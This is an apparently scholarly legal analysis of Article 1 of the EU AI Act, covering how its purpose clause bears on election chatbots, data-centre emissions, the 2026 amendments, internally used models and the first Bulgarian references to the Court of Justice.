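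The separate reading fits the wording of Article 1 worst, and the negotiators had moved away from it when they inserted the Charter formula. The narrow reading does not easily explain the Act's coverage of elections. The Charter guarantees a right to vote in European Parliament and municipal elections (Articles 39 and 40), but not in national elections or referendums. Point 8(b) of Annex III covers all of these votes, so the Act protects more of democracy than the Charter's voting rights do.

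The choice matters because the Act's main tests mention only health, safety and fundamental rights. Providers apply these tests when they assess risks under Article 9 and when they claim under Article 6(3) that a system in a listed area is not high-risk. The Commission applies one under Article 7 when it adds high-risk uses to Annex III. It can add uses only in the eight areas already in the annex, and none of them is the environment.

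Under the narrow reading, all these tests would miss harms to society that infringe nobody's rights. Smuha writes in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689* that AI can hamper both "individual and societal interests", but the Act's tests are much better suited to the individual ones.

The drafting history counts against the broad reading, which would fill this gap. The Parliament's versions of Articles 7 and 9 named democracy, the rule of law and the environment, and the negotiators removed all three. It would be odd if a single word in Article 1 restored them. The broad reading is therefore plausible only where something else in the Act supports it, as is the case for elections.

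### A chatbot that sways voters

Suppose a political party buys a chatbot that talks to undecided voters and adapts its arguments to each person's age, job and opinions. The chatbot is high-risk under point 8(b), because its developer sells it to influence votes. The exception in Article 6(3) cannot apply, because the chatbot profiles people. If the party instead converted an ordinary chatbot to this use, Article 25 would give the party the duties of a provider. But a general chatbot that favours one party without anyone intending it to would not be high-risk, because point 8(b) depends on the system's intended purpose.

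The developer must assess the risks to "health, safety or fundamental rights". On the narrow reading, it might find very few, because everyone can still vote freely and persuasion is a normal part of politics. The danger is the combined effect of thousands of private conversations that opponents and journalists cannot see or answer.

The broad reading is more convincing here because Recital 62 gives adverse effects on democracy as one reason for classing these systems as high-risk. It would make little sense to class a system as high-risk for that reason and then let the developer leave those effects out of the risk assessment.

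Even so, the protection has gaps. A political party is not normally a public body or a provider of public services, so it would not have to do the rights assessment in Article 27. The ban on manipulation in Article 5 applies only where there are manipulative or deceptive techniques and significant harm to a person or group. It might cover a chatbot that gives people the wrong polling date, but it wouldn't cover honest persuasion, however effective.

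The high-risk rules also start late, because the European Union postponed them in 2026. For the uses in Annex III, they now apply from 2 December 2027, after the French presidential election due that spring. Until then, the developer has no duty under the Act to assess risks to the election, although the chatbot must tell voters that it is an AI and the ban on manipulation applies. EU rules on political advertising may help in the meantime.

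### A data centre that harms no identifiable person

Suppose a company trains a general-purpose model and runs it for millions of users in a data centre powered by gas. The emissions add a little to climate change, but nobody can trace an illness or a loss to them.

The Act hardly applies to the energy that AI models use. A data centre is not an AI system, and no article limits a model's energy use. A company must document its model's energy consumption but does not have to publish the figure. Annex XI lists this item under the model's development, so the duty probably covers training and may not cover daily use, which can consume more energy over time. The rules on serious incidents do not apply either, since ordinary operation is neither an incident nor a malfunction.

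The argument that the duty to reduce systemic risks covers a model's emissions is weak. Harm to the climate is harm to society as a whole, but Article 3(65) requires a systemic risk to be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models. Emissions depend on how much electricity a model uses and where that electricity comes from.

The broad reading of Article 1 would change little, because no high-risk entry concerns energy use and the negotiators rejected the duties that would have applied. Article 37 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights could still have a modest effect. A court might rely on it to interpret Annex XI as covering the energy a model consumes in daily use, since Article 52(5) of the Charter allows courts to use principles in this way.

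Other EU law does more in this case. The Energy Efficiency Directive requires larger data centres to report their energy performance, whether or not they run AI. Dealing with the matter in energy law is reasonable, because a data centre that stores videos affects the climate in the same way as one that runs AI. But it means that the words "environmental protection" in Article 1 have very little effect.

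### The 2026 amendments and the level of protection

Recitals 1, 2 and 5 of the 2026 amending regulation mention only health, safety and fundamental rights when they describe what the Act protects. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* on the Act includes democracy and the rule of law but not the environment. These summaries suggest which interests the institutions think of first.

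The shorter list also appears in a binding rule, the new Article 2(13). It concerns high-risk systems that belong to products such as medical devices or toys, which already have their own EU safety laws. The Commission must specify by 2 August 2027 where companies may follow the product law instead of particular requirements of the AI Act. There are two conditions:

- The product law must protect "health, safety or fundamental rights" at least as well as the requirement that it replaces.
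- The change must not reduce the "overall level of protection" that the AI Act provides.

The word "or" could cause problems if, for example, the rules on medical devices protect patients' health as well as the AI Act does but are weaker on bias against minority patients. The Commission should not be able to drop the AI Act's rules on bias just because the protection of health is equivalent. The text supports this, since it compares the product law with "the requirement or obligation concerned", and the rules on bias protect people from both discrimination and physical harm.

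The omission of democracy and the environment matters less in practice. Products such as toys and lifts rarely affect elections, and the AI Act has almost no environmental requirements for the Commission to remove. The Commission may not limit Article 73, which includes a duty to report serious environmental harm. The second condition also lists no interests, so a court could read it in light of the full list in Article 1.

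In recital 2, the legislators presented the amendments as a whole as measures that businesses and others needed to make compliance easier "without reducing the level of protection" for health, safety and fundamental rights. The strongest reason to doubt this is the delay. Under Article 111(2), a high-risk system already on the market when the rules start to apply is exempt until its design changes significantly. Recital 39 extends this exemption to later copies of the same system. A company could launch a hiring tool in November 2027 and keep selling it for years without meeting the requirements, as long as it did not change the design significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030, but there is no such deadline for private employers.

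The amendments also weakened some duties directly. Companies previously had to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff knew enough about AI. Now they only have to "support the development" of that knowledge. Providers who decide that a system in a listed area is not high-risk now have to register less information about it.

The legislators had some reason to delay, because the standards and national authorities were not ready, and requirements that nobody can apply or check protect people poorly. The amendments also added the ban on non-consensual intimate images and gave the AI Office stronger enforcement powers. The assurance is fairly convincing for Article 2(13), which makes equivalent protection a legal condition. But it is wrong about the delay, which lowers protection for everyone assessed by a system that reaches the market before the new dates.

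## What Article 1 does in law

A company cannot infringe Article 1, because the article imposes no obligations. The Act's main fines are for breaches of other provisions. Paragraph 2 lists what the Act covers, and paragraph 1 matters when a court or an authority has to interpret another article.

### The list as a table of contents

Most of the seven points each correspond to one chapter. Point (a) is broad enough to cover all the rules on AI systems, and point (f) covers four chapters.

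| Point in Article 1(2) | Where the rules are | What they contain |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Common rules on AI systems | No single chapter; mainly II to IV | Everything under (b), (c) and (d) |
| (b) Prohibitions | Chapter II (Article 5) | Banned practices |
| (c) High-risk systems | Chapter III (Articles 6 to 49) | Classification, requirements, duties of providers and users, certification |
| (d) Transparency | Chapter IV (Article 50) | Telling people that they are dealing with AI; labelling deepfakes |
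| (e) General-purpose models | Chapter V (Articles 51 to 56) | Documentation, copyright policy, extra duties for models with systemic risk |
| (f) Monitoring, surveillance, governance, enforcement | Chapters VII, VIII, IX and XII | Authorities, the EU database, incident reports, inspections, fines |
| (g) Innovation | Chapter VI (Articles 57 to 63) | Sandboxes, real-world testing, help for smaller companies |

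The list in Article 1(2) stays the same when a chapter of the Act gains new rules. The July 2026 bans on intimate images and child sexual abuse material added two lettered points to Article 5, but Article 1(2)(b), which covers prohibited practices, needed no change. The European Commission's online overview, *AI Act*, treats the two bans as one new prohibition, the ninth, which takes effect in December 2026.

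The list also omits the voluntary codes in Chapter X, the duty in Article 4 to support staff's knowledge of AI, and the new Article 4a, which lets companies process sensitive data to correct bias. All of these provisions still apply. The first court cases on the Act are mostly about Article 86, the right to an explanation of certain AI-based decisions. That article is in Chapter IX, so it comes under point (f) only if "enforcement" includes what individuals can demand for themselves.

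### Subject matter and scope

The *Joint Practical Guide*, which Parliament, the Council and the Commission publish for people who draft EU laws, distinguishes a law's subject matter from its scope. Subject matter is what the law deals with, and scope is the set of situations and people to which it applies. In the AI Act, Article 1 covers the subject matter and Article 2 the scope.

An aircraft manufacturer who read only Article 1 would wrongly conclude that the Act's requirements for high-risk systems apply directly to AI in its planes. Article 1(2)(c) lists those requirements among the Act's contents, and an AI component that keeps a plane stable can be high-risk under Article 6(1). But under Article 2(2), as amended in 2026, only a handful of the Act's articles apply to systems in products such as aircraft, and the requirements in Chapter III are not among them. The Commission must instead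 take those requirements into account when it writes aviation rules.

The same guide tells drafters to keep wishes and political declarations out of the binding articles. Article 1(1) comes fairly close to being such a statement. The defence for including it is that a stated aim can affect how courts interpret the rest of the law.

### A powerful model that stays inside the company

Point (a) includes the use of AI systems, but point (e) covers only placing models on the market. This difference matters for a company that trains a very capable model and gives it only to its own engineers to write code and run experiments.

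As worded, the model rules don't apply. Article 2(1)(a), like point (e), covers models only when they are placed on the market. Article 3 defines this as first supplying a model for distribution or use on the EU market in the course of a commercial activity, and supplying it to a company's own engineers doesn't count. "Putting into service" does include supply for a company's own use, but the term applies only to AI systems. If the company built the model into a tool for ranking its own job applicants, that tool would therefore be a high-risk system under the Act. Very few duties would apply to the engineers' coding assistant.

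Recital 97, however, exempts a provider's own model from the model obligations if the company uses it for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. The exemption would be pointless if internal use never counted. The recital adds that models with systemic risk should "always" be subject to the relevant obligations. The company's model might well be one, since Article 51 presumes high-impact capabilities, and so systemic risk, above 10²⁵ operations of training compute. But both the recital and the definition in Article 3(63) exclude models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before release.

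The Commission's July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models interpret placing a model on the market broadly. Their examples include using a model for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for third parties, or that affect people's rights in the EU. The guidelines also treat a model's life cycle as starting with the main training run, so a company that plans a release has to consider systemic risks long before launch.

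The guidelines do not bind the Court of Justice, and their example is hard to reconcile with a definition that requires supply. The model rules probably cover a company's own model that runs its customer service, because the company at least provides something to customers. They probably do not cover a model that only helps researchers build the next model, however capable it is, because the company provides nothing to anyone outside.

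Article 1 does not fill this gap. Its protective aim is a reason to cover the research model, because someone could steal or misuse it before any sale. But that aim cannot make laboratory use count as supply on a market. Deleting point (e) would not close the gap either, because the limit in Article 2 would remain.

### How the Court interprets EU law

The Court of Justice interprets a provision by its wording, its context and the objectives of the law it belongs to. Advocate General Laila Medina follows this method in a recent opinion, which advises the Court before it rules but does not bind it. The case is about Facebook's 2015 claim that it "is and remains free", according to the Court's press release *A social network is not free when you pay with your data* (2026). EU consumer law forbids calling a service free if consumers must pay for it.

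Medina observes that the word "pay" does not necessarily mean paying money. For context, she looks at other EU laws that recognise business models in which people get digital services in exchange for their data. She argues that limiting payment to money would undermine the objective of consumer protection, because users may not know what their data is worth. She concludes that a service is not free if users must hand over data for commercial use.

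A purpose clause is evidence of a law's objective. The Court used the one in Article 1 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in *IAB Europe* (C-604/22), decided in March 2024. IAB Europe, an advertising industry body, had designed a standard for recording whether internet users consent to tracking. It argued that it was not a "controller", the GDPR's term for whoever decides why and how to process personal data. Citing Article 1 and two recitals, the Court explained that the definition of "controller" is broad because the GDPR aims for a high level of protection. IAB Europe could therefore be a joint controller even without direct access to the data. But it was not automatically responsible for what websites and advertisers later did with users' preferences, because the definition still required some influence over that later processing.

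Article 1 of the AI Act could be used in the same way to interpret the new ban on AI that makes non-consensual intimate images. Where such images are not the system's intended purpose, the ban on selling it applies only if users can produce them "without requiring significant technical modification" and the safeguards are inadequate. An open-source image generator may have a filter that anyone can remove by following a short online guide. The protective aim suggests that removing it is not a "significant" modification. The aim of supporting innovation favours some leniency towards open-source developers, and recital 12 of the amending regulation lets authorities consider how a developer releases its system. The protective reading is better here because a filter that any user can remove in minutes gives little protection.

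The purpose clause cannot override clear words, because the Court does not let context and objectives deprive a clear and precise provision of its effect. It also cannot create an obligation. For example, the word "human-centric" in Article 1 does not require a company to put a human in charge of a chatbot. Article 14 requires human oversight, but only for high-risk systems.

Article 1 can still do more than a recital. The Court has held that a recital cannot justify departing from the articles of a law, so if the two conflict, the article prevails. Article 1 has the same rank as the articles it helps to interpret. In practice the difference may be small, because the Court cites purpose clauses and recitals side by side, as it did in *IAB Europe*.

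### The first references to the Court

National courts can ask the Court of Justice how to interpret EU law, in what is called a reference for a preliminary ruling. The first references on the AI Act came from the Sofia District Court in Bulgaria.

According to Inside Global Tech, a blog by the law firm Covington, Case C-806/24 arose from a claim by the telecoms company Yettel against a customer over unpaid phone bills. The customer argued that Yettel's automatic calculation of fees came under Article 86(1). The case was lodged on 25 November 2024, and Parsa (2025), in *L'intelligence artificielle et protection du consommateur*, describes it as the first request for an interpretation of the Act.

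*Case C-806/24, YETTEL BULGARIA* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2025) lists the Sofia court's 17 questions, none of which cites Article 1. Some are about whether the customer may know which algorithm produced the invoice, and whether a judge may demand the source code. Many others are only about consumer law, such as whether a company can base a termination fee on the standard price when the customer had a promotional one.

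Question 6 comes closest, and it would derive a duty from a statement of purpose. Citing recitals 7 and 8 and Article 95(2)(a), it asks whether lawyers or senior judicial officers "with high moral and ethical standards" must be involved to guarantee a "human-centric" system. The answer is almost certainly no, because Article 95 is about voluntary codes and recitals cannot make them compulsory.

On 18 December 2025, the Court rejected a second request involving the same parties, C-502/25, as "manifestly inadmissible" (Official Journal of the European Union, *Case C-502/25, YETTEL BULGARIA II*, 2026). The Sofia court had not given enough information about why it needed an answer or how the EU provisions related to the national law in the case. The published notice does not mention the AI Act, so the order does not help interpret the Act. The status of the first request is less clear. Smith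 (2026), in *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts*, still treated it as undecided in May 2026.

None of the ten questions in Case C-245/25 cites Article 1. EU Law Radar's *Case C-245/25, DZI* reproduces the questions and lists the case as pending. The dispute is between two insurers, DZI and Lev Ins. MLex's *Bulgarian questions on ‘high-risk AI’ reach top EU court* (2026) reports that an expert used software that simulates a road accident from data the expert enters. The software was not meant for the EU market, and the expert adapted it to European standards. The Sofia court asks whether such software is high-risk, how far the expert must check and explain its results, and whether the Act can matter in a case that began before the relevant rules applied.

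The Act's wording and purpose can lead to different classifications of software used by an expert. Point 8 of Annex III covers AI intended for use "by a judicial authority or on their behalf" in researching facts and law. EU Law Radar notes that an expert is not a judicial authority, so a literal reading excludes the software. But recital 61 bases the classification on the risks of bias, error and opacity, which are the same whether the judge or the expert runs the program.

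EU Law Radar also cites the *SCHUFA* judgment (C-634/21) on credit scores. In that case, the Court treated calculating a score as an automated decision in itself if the bank that receives the score "draws strongly on" it.

The Act's purpose could plausibly settle whether a court-appointed expert acts "on behalf of" the court, because that phrase is open to interpretation. It helps less with "intended", because the classification depends on what the provider meant the software to be used for. A provider that sells accident simulations to engineers may never have had courts in mind.

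Timing is another obstacle. Smith argues that neither C-806/24 nor C-245/25 can succeed on the basis of Article 86, "at least not yet". Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, after both cases were referred, and the rules for the high-risk uses it depends on now start only in December 2027. No known ruling in any of the three cases relies on Article 1.

### The phone bill and the two aims

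Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation only if the decision is based on a high-risk system listed in Annex III, and phone billing is not on that list. A program that multiplies minutes by a tariff is probably not an AI system, since Article 3(1) requires an AI system to infer how to generate its outputs. The customer's argument therefore fails on the Act's clear wording, and the high level of protection in Article 1 does not change that. He would do better to rely on consumer law, which Article 2(9) leaves intact.

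The dispute would be harder if Yettel used AI to assess customers' creditworthiness before deciding which contracts to offer them. That is a high-risk use under Annex III. Once the rules apply, a rejected customer would have a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The Act does not specify how detailed the explanations must be.

The market aim favours a short explanation in a standard form. Phone companies could then use the same system and the same letter in every member state, and software suppliers could keep their methods secret. If every customer could demand the source code, fewer companies would adopt such systems, even though the Act is supposed to promote their uptake. The protective aim favours enough detail for the customer to find a mistake and challenge it. Parsa takes this side, arguing that automating contractual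 decisions requires strengthening fundamental rights and cannot justify diluting them.

Article 1 gives some help in deciding how much explanation Article 86 requires. It promotes uptake "while ensuring" a high level of protection, so an explanation that nobody could use to contest a decision would not be enough. It does not help the customer get the source code, because Article 86 covers only the "main elements" of the decision.

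The Court reached a similar result under the GDPR in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025. A phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. The judges held that she was entitled to an intelligible account of how the check had used her data, and that a complex formula alone would not be enough. If the company claimed trade secrets, it would have to show the information to an authority or court, which would weigh the company's interests against hers. Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so in many such cases the customer would rely on the GDPR.

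### Guidelines and the code of practice

Authorities and companies have had to interpret the Act without waiting for the Court. The Commission's February 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices open with a shortened statement of the Act's aims, but they rely mostly on the purpose of each ban. For example, the ban on emotion recognition at work has an exception for medical or safety reasons. The guidelines interpret this exception narrowly, so it does not cover general monitoring of stress. Article 1 is too general to settle that question, and the reasons come from recital 44, which cites the weak scientific basis of such systems and the imbalance of power at work.

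The 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI models uses Article 1 more openly, adopting the purpose in Article 1(1) almost word for word as its "overarching objective". The code refers to the harmful effects of "AI" instead of "AI systems", which makes more sense in a code about models. Providers can sign this voluntary code to help show that they comply with Articles 53 and 55.

The commitments come from Articles 53 and 55. For interpreting them, the code's safety and security chapter sets a narrower aim than Article 1 does: to assess and mitigate systemic risks. That aim is more useful to a company deciding how thoroughly to test a model, because the company does not also have to weigh the internal market and the uptake of AI.
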